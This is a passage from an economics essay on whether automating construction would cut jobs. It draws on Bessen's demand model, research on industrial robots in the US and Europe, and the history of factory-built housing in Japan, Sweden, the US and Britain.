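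Automation probably didn't cause the collapse in employment after 2000, but this evidence doesn't show that it was harmless. It may well have contributed more to the slow decline over the previous decades.

### Textiles, steel and cars

Over a longer period, factory jobs and productivity often rose together. In the United States, the labour needed to make a yard of cotton cloth fell by a factor of nearly thirty during the nineteenth century. Americans bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) finds that employment in textiles, steel and cars rose and later fell. Broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

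Bessen explains the turn by supposing that people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value between $0 and $10 a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. At $8 a yard, they buy enough for the top 20% of uses. If the price falls by an eighth, to $7, they buy enough for 30%, so sales rise by half. At $2, they already buy enough for 80% of uses, so a cut of an eighth, to $1.75, raises sales by only 3%. If the price falls because each worker makes more cloth, the first cut increases employment by about 31%, and the second reduces it by about 10%.

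Bessen fitted a curve of this kind to each industry's history and calculated the price elasticity of demand at the beginning and end.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. The curves fit closely, but it isn't hard to fit a smooth curve to a quantity that rises for a century and then levels off. The model also predicts too much employment in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, as one would expect, since imports took over more of the market in those years.

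In Bessen's model, automation adds jobs if the elasticity of demand is above 1, whereas for a new house it would have to be above 3.3. The model treats labour as the only cost, so a 1% saving in labour cuts the price by 1%, compared with 0.3% for a house. With a house's cost shares, even cotton cloth in 1810 would have lost jobs as looms improved, and steel in 1860 would only just have gained them. Cloth avoided the higher threshold because all its inputs became cheaper. Its price eventually fell by about as much as the labour needed to make it, which couldn't have happened if raw cotton had kept its old price. For the same to happen with houses, materials and land would have to become much cheaper, and using robots on site doesn't reduce the price of either.

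### Housing, repairs and roads on the same path

New housing in the United States seems to be well past the turning point, since published estimates of its demand elasticity are below 1. Economists have also long classed housing, food and clothing as necessities, but this is weaker evidence, because Americans still bought far more cloth when it became cheap.

Many people would like a larger home, or one of their own instead of a shared one. In Bessen's terms, these are uses of housing that are too expensive at current prices. In San Francisco, however, land and planning rules keep prices high, so automating construction wouldn't meet much of this need even if it made building cheaper.

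Demand for repair and renovation is probably closer to the early demand for cotton, because owners put off so much of the work. A leaking roof can't wait, but owners would do many less urgent jobs sooner if prices fell. This is a guess, because we lack good estimates of the elasticity.

Demand for infrastructure varies more by country. The idea behind Bessen's model goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who observed in 1844 that if stone became cheaper, people would find new uses for it in buildings and in paving roads. A country with few paved roads may still be at that stage, but Americans already have most of the roads they want.

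Construction also differs from all three of Bessen's industries in that its productivity has not risen for half a century, so there is no recent American evidence of how buyers would respond to a large and lasting fall in building costs. Existing estimates of buyers' response come from much smaller price changes and might be a poor guide to what would happen if building costs halved.

### Why trade weakens the comparison with building

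A finished office block can't be shipped from China to the United States, so construction has no close equivalent of the import competition that closed furniture factories. A projection that applies manufacturing's total job losses to construction therefore includes import-related losses that are very unlikely there.

The years before 2000 are a fairer comparison. Manufacturing employment fell by about 0.5% a year between 1979 and 2000, compared with about 3% a year from 2000 to 2007. The 49% loss in the 2018 projection, spread over forty years, is about 1.7% a year, or about 1% a year after allowing for the employment growth the study assumes. Even the lower rate is about twice manufacturing's rate of decline before the surge in Chinese imports. Imports of steel and clothing also contributed to that earlier decline. There was no net loss in the 1990s if we include the temporary workers whom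 factories hired through agencies, because the statistics record them as service workers.

The lack of trade can also work against building workers. A factory that automates can win customers abroad, or win back customers from foreign rivals, and so keep its workers busy. American housebuilders serve only American demand, so they cannot export the extra homes that automation could let their workers build.

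Factory-built construction would expose some building work to foreign competition. The work might divide as it did with sofas and sewing kits. A finished room is mostly air and expensive to ship, so its maker has a reason to stay near the site. Flat wall panels, cut timber, window frames and kitchen cabinets pack tightly, and a foreign factory could supply them. If more of each house arrives in flat packs, the people who make those parts will face more of the competition that American furniture workers faced.

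This could also mislead anyone measuring automation in construction. If a contractor replaced on-site carpentry with imported panels, fewer people would put up each house, and output per site worker would rise. The figures would look as if machines had replaced the carpenters, even though workers abroad had taken over much of the job. If the panels were made in the US instead, some of the lost construction jobs would reappear as manufacturing jobs.

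The way manufacturing shrank may be a useful guide for the building trades. Autor and colleagues found that in areas exposed to Chinese competition, a drop in young people entering manufacturing accounted for 56% of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2019. Most existing workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired. If automation shrinks the building trades in the same way, apprenticeships will fall before layoffs rise.

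## What studies of industrial robots found about jobs, wages and firms

There were too few robots to explain much of the collapse in American factory employment after 2000, but economists have measured what happened in the industries, areas and firms that installed them. Firms that buy robots usually take on more workers, while their competitors tend to lose them, so the measured effect on jobs depends on what economists count.

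Most studies of industries and regions use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. The federation counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without a human operator and users can reprogram it for several manual jobs, such as welding, painting and packing. Cranes and lifts don't qualify, and neither would an excavator with a driver. Construction has therefore long had very few robots by this definition, even though it uses a lot of machinery.

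### Industries in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots raised annual labour productivity growth by about 0.36 percentage points, which compounds to a gain of about 5% over the period. Robots also lowered the prices of the industries' products. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

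An industry may buy robots because it is already growing, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. To deal with this, Graetz and Michaels also used a measure of how replaceable each industry's workers were, based on the tasks they did before robots were common. An industry full of welders had more reason to buy robots than one full of tailors, whatever was happening to its sales. An earlier version of their study found that robots raised wages, and found some evidence that low-skilled and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

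The main weakness is that industries with many robots differ from industries with few in many other ways. *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) found that the effects disappear when industries that hardly use robots are left out of the comparison. The original estimates may therefore partly reflect other differences between industries, such as those between car plants and building sites.

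Results for the United States are more negative. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 19 American industries and found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of about 0.9% in an industry's wage bill, relative to other industries. Manufacturing added about seven robots per thousand workers on average, which implies a relative fall of 6.3%. The comparison controls for competition from China, but 19 industries is a small sample. The better-known part of Acemoglu and Restrepo's work compares places rather than industries.

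### Local labour markets in the United States and Germany

Nobody had counted the robots in each American town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each area was from the industries it had:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added per thousand workers)

In an invented example, carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers and employ 4% of an area's workforce, so they contribute 2 robots per thousand workers to the area's exposure. The full calculation also subtracts the robots that an industry would have added simply by growing.

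Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. The research on Chinese imports had also relied on trends in other rich countries. They then compared 722 US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. The areas more exposed to robots had not been doing worse than others in the two decades before 1990.

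Relative to other areas, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%. The fall in employment was equal to about six jobs per robot. The rise in Chinese imports had an effect about 2.5 times as large.

The national loss should be smaller than the local one, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and receive some of the profits. To allow for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which robots cut costs by 30% and each does the work of three people. The model gives a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot. The United States added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, so it would have lost about 400,000 jobs. The national estimate is less reliable than the local one because it depends on the model's assumptions.

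Construction employment fell in the exposed areas, even though the robots were in factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to weaker local demand, since people who lose factory pay spend less on building work, shopping and haircuts. Manufacturing accounted for only 0.16 percentage points of the 0.45-point fall in the employment rate, so nearly two other jobs were lost for every factory job. The knock-on effect in the 2018 projection is much smaller, with about one further job lost for every five displaced building workers.

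The local ratio would probably be too high for construction, though. Most buyers of cars made cheaper by robots live elsewhere, whereas most buyers of cheaper houses would live nearby and have more left to spend in local shops, unless landowners took the saving.

The American results depend heavily on the car industry, which accounts for 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between areas. Anything else that hurt car towns in those years could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of robots in car plants and in other industries separately and found them similar, although the estimate for other industries was less precise. Extending the period to 2014 makes the employment effect about 40% smaller and the wage effect about 40% larger, perhaps because lower wages eventually brought some jobs back.

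They found no such losses from investment in other machinery or in computers. If anything, areas whose industries invested more in those did slightly better. Long experience with excavators and nail guns is therefore a poor guide to how machines without operators would affect the building trades.

In Germany, other industries added about as many jobs as manufacturing lost. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs but added about two elsewhere, so total employment hardly changed. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from one another, such as IT, cleaning and security. The effect on construction jobs was close to zero.

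The German offset is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Dauth and colleagues calculated margins of error in two ways, one of them designed for this kind of exposure measure. With that stricter method and all their control variables, neither the loss in manufacturing nor the gain elsewhere is quite statistically significant at the usual level.

The gain outside manufacturing also came mainly from robots in car plants. Germany exports many cars, so a carmaker that cut its costs could find new customers abroad and then buy more services at home. Builders can't export houses, so the German offset would be hard to repeat in construction.

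Workers already in German factories were more likely to stay at their original plant if their area was more exposed to robots. Their employers moved them to other, often better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave their plant lost earnings. Young people bore most of the displacement because factories hired fewer of them, and more of them went to university instead of taking vocational training. Displacement was also concentrated in areas with weaker unions. A car plant with thousands of employees can find other work for a welder much more easily than a ten-person building firm can for a bricklayer.

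### How adopters grow while their industry shrinks

Records of individual firms seem to contradict the American results. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) used surveys, customs and tax records, and robot suppliers' client lists to identify 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. They made up 1% of the 55,390 firms in the data but had 20% of the jobs. Employment at these firms grew by about 11% more than at similar firms in the same industry and area. When larger firms are given more weight, the difference is 5.4%.

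Firms that adopt robots can add jobs while their industry loses them, because they take customers from rivals. Suppose ten identical firms each employ 100 people to make 100 doors a day. One buys robots that cut the labour in each door by 30%, lowers its price and sells 160 doors a day. It now needs 112 workers (160 × 0.7), so it hires 12. If lower prices raise the industry's total sales by only 20 doors a day, the other 40 come from rivals, who need 40 fewer workers. The industry as a whole loses 28 jobs, or 2.8%.

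Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo measured rivals' losses by comparing firms in the same main industry whose other products competed to different degrees with those of robot users. A 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among a firm's competitors was associated with a 2.5% fall in the firm's employment. At the sample's average adoption rate of 20%, the adopters' own growth added 0.7% to an industry's employment and the rivals' losses subtracted 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%.

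Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019) found a similar pattern in Spain, where they compared firms that bought robots with firms that had been similar before the purchase. According to their VoxEU summary, *Robots and firms*, firms without robots lose 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales rises from zero to one half. That averages 2% for each rise of 10 percentage points, close to the French figure.

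*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found the same pattern in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020. It identified 218 robot users among nearly 47,000 firms by checking for robot imports.

| Change at firms that bought robots, relative to others | France | Spain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +20% | +20 to 25% | +15% |
| Employment | +11% | +10% | +4% |
| Labour's share | −4.3 points | −5 to −7 points | −4.6 points |

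For France and the Netherlands, output here means value added. Dutch firms without robots also lost out, with hours worked falling by 6% when robot adoption by their competitors rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ.

None of these studies is an experiment, and firms that buy robots tend to be more productive already and are often growing faster. The researchers adjust for past size and productivity, but not for things they can't observe, such as a good new manager. The estimates therefore probably exaggerate how much robots help the firms that adopt them. They could exaggerate the harm to rivals too, because a firm may lose customers to a better-run competitor whether or not that competitor has robots. The French estimate for whole industries also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

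In the Dutch data, a firm counts as a robot user once it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo put the average price of one robot at $44,000 to $88,000, depending on the industry. Some of the 218 firms may therefore have bought very little, but the results were similar with other thresholds.

More recent American evidence supports the finding that jobs shift from rivals to firms that adopt robots, but not the finding that total employment falls. *Robots and Work*, a study of US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, finds that employment rose by 15% at plants that adopted robots, compared with similar plants that did not, and that job advertisements increased by about 150%. Plants without robots lost workers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out within each industry.

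Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen also cite research from France and Finland that found no harm to low-skilled workers. That research measured spending on many kinds of advanced equipment, some of which helps people do their jobs instead of taking over their tasks. It therefore doesn't really contradict the robot studies, but it does show that the results depend heavily on what is counted as automation.

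### Winners and losers among workers

A firm can employ more people after buying robots and still lay off many of its production workers. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, linked records of Danish workers, firms and robots. He found that firms that adopted robots increased output, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. Their sales rose by about 20% on average, but their wage bill rose by only 8%.

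*The effects of automation on worker wages* (Madon, 2025) reports that Humlum also found that robots reduced the real wages of Danish production workers. To estimate effects across the economy, Humlum had to model how workers choose new occupations when robots arrive, so the wage result depends partly on the accuracy of that model. If changing occupation is harder for production workers than the model implies, they would lose more than Humlum estimated.

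The Dutch study follows individual workers more directly. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen separated workers whose tasks robots could do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, from everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by about 5.4% in the first group and rose by 3.4% for other workers.

These figures mix changes in pay with differences between the people firms employ. When the researchers compared the same person's wages over time, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Part of the larger gap predated the robots, because the firms that later bought them already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots couldn't do.

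The 1% loss is the better estimate of the change in pay for someone who keeps working, but it doesn't capture all the losses. Workers in the first group also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed, and hourly wages can't be measured for people without jobs. The main Dutch comparison of wages before and after adoption ends one year after the robots arrive, so it can't show whether the losses grow.

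Robots at competing firms also had uneven effects on pay. They lowered it for workers in routine jobs, even where the employer had no robots, but raised it for others, presumably because demand for their skills rose across the industry. If the same pattern held in construction, a bricklayer whose employer had no robots could still lose income because a rival firm used them.

### Prices, labour's share and large firms

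Graetz and Michaels found lower output prices in industries that used more robots, and Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French exporters cut their prices after adopting robots. Both findings are in the direction theory predicts. But exporters compete with firms from many countries, so they have more reason to lower prices than a builder in a city where land is scarce.

Labour's share fell at firms that used robots in all three countries in the table. The evidence for whole industries is slightly less consistent. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a fall in American industries that adopted more robots. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect in their early results, according to Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, but later researchers cite the published version of their study as finding a fall.

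Labour's share can fall without workers' pay falling. Average wages did not change at Spanish firms that used robots. Labour's share fell because output grew much faster than employment, so owners and machine suppliers received more of the proceeds.

Large firms are much more likely to buy robots. In France, 13% of firms in the top 1% of their industry by sales adopted them, compared with almost none in the bottom fifth. In the Netherlands, the top 2.5% of firms by value added accounted for more than 35% of adoption in 2020.

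Mileni Munari (2025) explains this with a model in which automation has fixed costs, which a productive firm can spread over more output. If installing and programming a robot costs $200,000, for example, that comes to $2 a part for a firm making 100,000 parts but $40 a part for one making 5,000. The larger firm buys the robot, cuts its costs and takes customers from the smaller one, which then has even less output to spread a robot's cost over.

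This could make an industry steadily more concentrated, but in France the change was modest. If robot users start with 20% of an industry's sales and grow by 20% more than everyone else over five years, their share rises to only about 23%.

Labour's share of income in French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, although it rose at the average firm. The overall share fell because labour's share dropped at firms that used robots, which were already large enough to pull down the total. The further growth of these firms accounted for only 0.14 points of the decline. Robots seem to have had more effect on how large French firms divided their income than on which firms were large.

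### From factory robots to building sites

These studies contain almost no direct evidence about robots that do building work. The effects on construction jobs in the United States and Germany came from robots in factories. The Dutch data include construction firms, but Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen list manufacturing, mining, energy and transport as the sectors with substantial adoption. Carmaking dominates the robot counts. In Germany, it added more than 100 robots per thousand workers in twenty years, while many other industries added hardly any.

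Firms that adopted robots grew by taking business from their rivals. This result is the most likely to carry over to construction, because contractors bid against one another for the same projects. Labour's share would probably also fall at the contractors that adopt robots, as the task model predicts.

Contractors might still find it harder than manufacturers to recover the cost of robots. Most factory robots stay in one place and repeat a task on parts that come to them. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to specialists who install, program and maintain them. A factory can spread this cost over years of similar work, but a robot that moves between building sites may have to be set up again at each one. Dutch robot users averaged about 65 robots each, and few American construction firms are large enough to keep that many in use.

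The studies are an even weaker guide to how many jobs highly automated construction would eliminate, because robots still do only a small part of factory work. The United States had 255 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2020. If each does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, the robots did about 7% of the combined work of people and robots. To do half of the work, the country would need about 3,300 robots per 10,000 workers, 13 times as many as it had in 2020.

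Published estimates of job losses per robot give very different results when applied to highly automated construction. American construction has about eight million payroll employees, so replacing half of their work would take about 1.3 million robots if each did the work of three people. At Acemoglu and Restrepo's national rate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot, the United States would lose 4.4 million jobs. At the German rate for manufacturing, construction would lose about 2.3 million. At the German rate for all employment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the United States would gain about 400,000.

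The middle figure is fairly close to the 2018 projection of 2.7 million only by coincidence. It is an estimate for German factories multiplied by an assumed number of American building robots, and it is no better a forecast than the other two.

The effect of each extra robot may also change as robots spread. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their results to calculate that if the world's stock of robots quadrupled in ten years, the share of Americans with jobs would be one percentage point lower. But they warned that employment and wages might respond differently once robots were widespread, and that some effects might take a long time to appear.

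Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, reanalysed American commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and found that the effect on employment becomes positive once robot use passes a certain level. This is a good reason not to assume that job losses keep rising in proportion to robot use, but much weaker evidence that heavy automation creates jobs. Few American areas had many robots in those years, and the positive effect presumably depends on a few car-making areas.

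## What happened when buildings were made in factories

Robots were worth their cost in car plants partly because the work was brought to them. Factory-built construction also brings the work to the machines, so it is the closest available test of whether construction could follow manufacturing. Building in factories has often been faster than building on site, but it has lowered costs much less consistently. The largest savings have come from American manufactured homes, and robots contributed little to those savings.

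| | Homes a year | Share of the market | Automation | Cost compared with site building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, prefabricated houses | About 100,000 | About one in eight new homes | High for frames and panels, lower for finishing | Similar or higher |
| Sweden, factory-built homes | Very roughly 15,000 to 35,000 | More than half of new homes | Machines frame and nail panels, people do most of the rest | 19% lower, by one estimate |
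| US, manufactured homes | About 103,000 in 2025 | Equal to about 10% of single-family starts | Low | 27 to 65% lower, before land |
| US, Operation Breakthrough (1969 to mid-1970s) | Nearly 3,000 prototypes in total | Negligible | Varied by producer | No lasting saving |

Good comparisons of labour hours are rare, because they have to count the hours in the factory as well as those on site.

### Japan's better houses at no lower price

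Japanese companies such as Sekisui House, Daiwa House and Toyota's housing business make frames and wall panels in factories. A few deliver steel-framed room units that are about 80% complete when they leave the plant. Welding robots and automated cutting lines do much of the structural work, while people do more of the fitting out. Output has fallen from about a quarter of a million homes a year in the early 1990s, along with Japanese housebuilding in general.

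These houses usually cost as much as conventional ones, or more. The makers sell them on earthquake resistance, long guarantees and a choice of layouts, and spend heavily on show homes and sales staff. Whatever the factories save on labour seems to go into better houses, selling costs and profit. Japan is good evidence that automated house factories can survive for decades without selling houses for less than conventional builders do.

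Japan's conventional builders have also automated part of their work. Carpenters used to cut the joints of traditional timber-framed houses by hand. Computer-controlled machines in separate plants now cut the frames for more than nine in ten of these houses, though they are not classed as prefabricated in the statistics. The cut timber travels in flat bundles, and a small builder can order it without owning a factory. This may be the most widespread automation of a building trade anywhere, but it covers only one trade. Japan's "site-built" houses therefore already include some factory savings, which narrows the gap between them and prefabricated houses.

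### Sweden's timber factories

Factories supply more than half of Sweden's new homes and 85% of its single-family houses, according to JPMorganChase's *Unlocking housing affordability through innovative construction*. In a typical plant, machines cut and nail timber panels, and workers add insulation, windows and cladding. Some plants join the panels into complete rooms.

JPMorganChase credits these methods with 19% lower construction costs and 10% higher labour productivity. The two figures are hard to reconcile. A 10% rise in output per hour means about 9% fewer hours for the same building. If labour were half of construction cost, as Potter estimates for American houses, that would cut the total by less than 5%. The other 14 points would have to come from lower wages in factories, less waste, cheaper purchasing or simpler designs, unless factories are used for buildings that are easier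 to make. The bank takes both figures from other research, so they may not describe the same projects.

Factories dominate housebuilding in Sweden, yet Eurostat's comparisons have long put Swedish building prices among the highest in the European Union. High wages and strict standards could explain the high prices, and houses might cost even more without factories.

Sweden has not solved the problem of uneven demand either. The number of homes started fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023 as interest rates rose, and the factories lost work along with other builders.

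### America's cheap factory homes

American manufactured homes grew out of travel trailers, which the government used to house defence workers during the Second World War. By 1973 the industry was shipping 580,000 homes a year, about half the number of single-family housing starts (Herbert, Reed and Shen, *Comparison of the Costs of Manufactured and Site-Built Housing*, 2023). A federal building code for these homes took effect in 1976. It overrides state and local codes, so a factory can sell the same design in many places. It also sets standards for how the finished home must perform, which leaves makers freer to choose cheap materials and methods.

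In 2021, a manufactured home cost an average of $72 per square foot, compared with $144 for a site-built house without its land. These averages don't account for delivery or differences in features, so Herbert and his co-authors compared similar homes and included the cost of transport and installation. In a later presentation of the results, Herbert (2024) reported that, excluding land, a single-section home cost 35% as much as a comparable site-built one. The figure was 60% for a double-section home and 73% for a newer type designed to look more like a conventional house.

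Including land reduces the percentage saved on a factory-built home but not the dollar amount, because the lot costs the same for either kind of home. Including a $185,000 lot, the single-section home costs 70% as much as its site-built equivalent, the double-section 80% and the newer type 86%.

A saving of 65%, excluding land, is too large to come from labour alone. Herbert points to factories in low-wage areas and to cheaper designs that the federal code permits. Axios' *New housing law could reinvent the mobile home* (2026) adds standard materials, central purchasing and a stable workforce sheltered from the weather. Workers still do much of the assembly manually, using nail guns, jigs and overhead cranes.

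Some of the gap may reflect differences in the homes themselves. Manufactured homes used about 35% more energy per square foot than detached houses in 2015, although the research that Herbert and colleagues review finds little difference in overall quality or lifespan.

Large savings have not protected the industry from slumps. Hudson's *State of the U.S. Manufactured Housing Stock* (2026) reports that shipments peaked at 373,143 homes in 1998, later fell to 49,717, and recovered to 102,738 in 2025. Easy credit had inflated the 1990s boom. When borrowers defaulted, repossessed homes flooded the market and lenders left, and by 2014 more than half of the 88 manufacturers had gone. Shipments were falling again in early 2026, according to the Manufactured Housing Institute's *MHI Economic Report April 2026*.

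### Operation Breakthrough

In 1969, the US government tried to create a mass market for factory-built housing. George Romney, the housing secretary, had run American Motors and wanted housebuilders to learn from carmakers. Under Operation Breakthrough, his department chose 22 producers and paid for nearly 3,000 prototype homes on nine sites. The homes used concrete panels, steel and timber modules, and other systems. Romney planned to test the designs, persuade states to accept them without separate approvals, and combine scattered orders into a market large enough to support factories.

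That market did not last. President Nixon suspended new commitments under the main housing subsidies in January 1973, and American housing starts then fell from about 2.4 million in 1972 to under 1.2 million in 1975. Most producers gave up. The prototypes were expensive, as prototypes usually are, so their costs are a poor guide to what mass production might have achieved. The programme encouraged states to set up approval systems for factory-built housing, but it never showed that factories could build homes for less than site builders could.

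In *Building Even Better Homes*, Martín and McCoy (2019) reviewed half a century of federal housing research and found that calls for such programmes usually came while the industry was growing. A factory takes years to plan and fill with orders, so one planned during a boom can easily open in a slump.

### What faster building is worth

A factory can make walls or rooms while another crew lays the foundations, and rain doesn't stop the factory work. JPMorganChase, which finances housing and wants factory methods to spread, estimates that they can shorten certain projects by 30 to 50% and cut construction costs by 20 to 30%. But it calls the evidence mixed and puts the average time saving for modular housing at just two months.

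Finishing a single house two months early saves the builder only about $4,100 in interest, or 0.6% of the sale price. This assumes an 8% interest rate and, using the NAHB's figures, an average of about $305,000 tied up during construction. That average is the $91,000 lot plus half of the $428,000 building cost, since the builder spends that money gradually. Building more houses with the same capital would add to the gain.

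Speed matters more for rented flats. Suppose a block costs $25 million to build and has 100 flats that rent for $2,000 a month each. Opening two months early brings in up to $400,000 of extra rent, or 1.6% of the cost, on top of any interest saved. The case for paying for speed is even stronger for emergency housing.

RISMedia, a real estate news service, describes a Harvard study of six sites in California, Minnesota and Rhode Island where nonprofit developers used factory-built housing. Most of the projects were faster and cheaper than they would otherwise have been. Six projects by developers who had chosen the method are a weak basis for generalising. The researchers concluded that no single approach suits every project.

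Factory construction can finish a building sooner without reducing the labour it takes. If ten people work in the factory while ten others work on the site, the building can go up in half the time ten people would take, with the same total hours of work.

### Why the savings are usually small

Potter argues that factories rarely get to repeat the same job often enough. Sites differ in slope, soil and utility connections, and local rules and climates change the design. Even single-family houses, the largest market in American construction, number only about a million a year, compared with about 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones. He thinks buyers' taste for unusual houses matters much less.

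Transport costs further split this market into regions. Lorries can carry large parts economically for only about a day's drive, so a company can't serve the whole country from one plant. The manufactured-home industry had 151 plants in August 2025, according to the Manufactured Housing Institute's *MHI Monthly Exclusive Economic Report*. At 2025 shipment levels, each plant makes about 680 homes a year, or two or three each working day.

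Building in factories also adds costs that site builders avoid. A factory-built room needs a stiffer structure to survive a motorway journey and a crane lift. Two adjacent rooms may each need their own wall where a site-built house has one, and a crew must then join the structure, pipes and wires. Materials such as timber, plasterboard and concrete already come from large, efficient factories, so moving the final assembly indoors does little to make them cheaper.

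Whether factory-built homes are cheaper than site-built ones depends on how many the plant sells. In an invented example, a plant saves $27,000 of labour on each home but spends $12,000 of that on transport, cranes, stronger frames and joints. That leaves $15,000 a home to cover fixed costs such as rent, managers and interest. If these come to $9 million a year, the plant must sell 600 homes a year to match the cost of site building. Its homes are $6,000 cheaper than site-built ones if it sells 1,000, and $15,000 more expensive if it sells 300.

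If the plant adds robots that save another $5,000 a home but cost $6 million a year, it must sell 750 homes a year, rather than 600, to match the cost of site building. The robots pay for themselves only above 1,200 sales. At 300 sales, each home costs $30,000 more than a site-built one. The need for such high volume may be why American manufactured-home plants, which average 680 homes a year, have stayed with nail guns.

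### The case for steadier orders, common codes and better finance

Supporters of factory building accept much of this but think governments and lenders could change the conditions. JPMorganChase recommends combining orders into multi-year pipelines, aligning codes and inspections between places, and adapting loans to factories. A site builder's lender typically releases money as the building rises, but a factory may require a deposit, typically 10%, and has to buy materials long before anything appears on the site.

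Alana Lavoie of Habitat for Humanity Canada, a charity that builds homes, complained to a Canadian parliamentary inquiry that public funding followed stages of site work, such as finishing the drywall (House of Commons of Canada, *Advancements in Home Building Technologies*, 2026). Kevin Lee, who heads the Canadian Home Builders' Association, put more blame on differences between municipalities' zoning, bylaws and site rules than on finance or technology.

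America's manufactured homes partly support the case for common codes. They are the only American homes with a national building code, and they are by far the cheapest. Modular homes, which must meet state or local codes, tend to cost more than manufactured ones even after allowing for size and design, according to the housing nonprofit Ivory Innovations. But the national code also allows cheaper designs, so uniformity doesn't explain all of the savings. The code also didn't create a mass market, because many local governments restrict where owners can put these homes.

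Martín and McCoy think building codes have become a weaker obstacle since the early 2000s, because nearly all places have adopted codes and some stricter rules have even encouraged new products. The barrier posed by boom and bust has changed little. This suggests that steady orders would help more than further work on codes. But steady orders are much harder for a government to provide, because they depend on interest rates and on budgets that a later government can cut, as Nixon's did.

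Even if a factory cut total labour by a third and added no costs of its own, construction would become only about 17% cheaper. Savings of 20 to 30% would also require cheaper materials, simpler designs or lower overheads. Supporters may be right that these are possible, but site builders could make some of the same changes, such as using simpler floor plans.

### Katerra

Katerra, founded in California in 2015, raised roughly $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It aimed to avoid subcontractors' margins and poor coordination by designing buildings, making their parts and acting as the general contractor itself. It bought architecture and construction firms, opened factories in several states, and developed its own windows and light fittings. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

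Poor management is the most convincing explanation for Katerra's collapse. The company tried to reinvent many businesses at once, before any of them worked reliably, and its construction projects ran late and over budget. Its factories also had high fixed costs. American housebuilding was growing in 2020 and 2021, so a general slump did not cause the collapse, but the pandemic and rising material prices made things worse for a company already losing money.

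Katerra's technology was mostly familiar. Other companies make wall panels and roof trusses at a profit, so Katerra's failure is weak evidence against those products. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a company can quickly remove the cost of coordinating construction by owning every step.

Stephen Shang, whose company Falcon Structures turns shipping containers into buildings, thinks many off-site manufacturers go bankrupt because they don't understand factory efficiency (HUD's *PD&R at the 2025 Industrial Housing Summit*). His plant relies more on careful organisation than on heavy machinery. The bankruptcy of Katerra, which built apartment blocks, is hard to explain this way, because its co-founder Michael Marks had run Flextronics, one of the world's largest electronics manufacturers.

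### The British factories

Legal & General, a large British insurer, set up a modular housing business in 2016 with a huge factory near Leeds. The business planned to make about 3,000 homes a year but completed only a few hundred in total. It stopped taking on new work in May 2023, after losses of more than £170 million, and blamed planning delays and the pandemic for a shortage of orders.

High fixed costs and too few sales explain most of this failure. Management is also partly responsible, because it chose the factory's size before it had the orders to fill it. A wealthy parent company could keep the plant open for years but could not make local councils approve sites on the factory's timetable.

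Ilke Homes, a modular housebuilder in North Yorkshire, collapsed in June 2023, about six months after raising £100 million. It employed more than a thousand people and owed about £320 million to creditors, including the government's housing agency. Ilke had a long list of planned homes, but it had moved from selling modules to developing whole sites, which tied up money in land and made its factory depend even more on planning permission. Higher interest rates then made new investors harder to find.

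Several other British modular housebuilders failed or closed between 2022 and 2024, so poor management probably doesn't explain every case. Conventional housebuilders faced the same planning system and interest rates, and most of them survived. They could start fewer houses and stop hiring subcontractors, while modular firms still had to pay factory rent and permanent staff.

The technology was part of the problem, though. If modules had saved, say, a quarter of the cost of each home, the factories could have survived much longer periods of low output, or cut their prices to win more orders. The British companies never showed savings on that scale at the volumes they reached. Neither factory reached full capacity, so we don't know whether they would have done so there.

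### D.R. Horton and Promise Robotics

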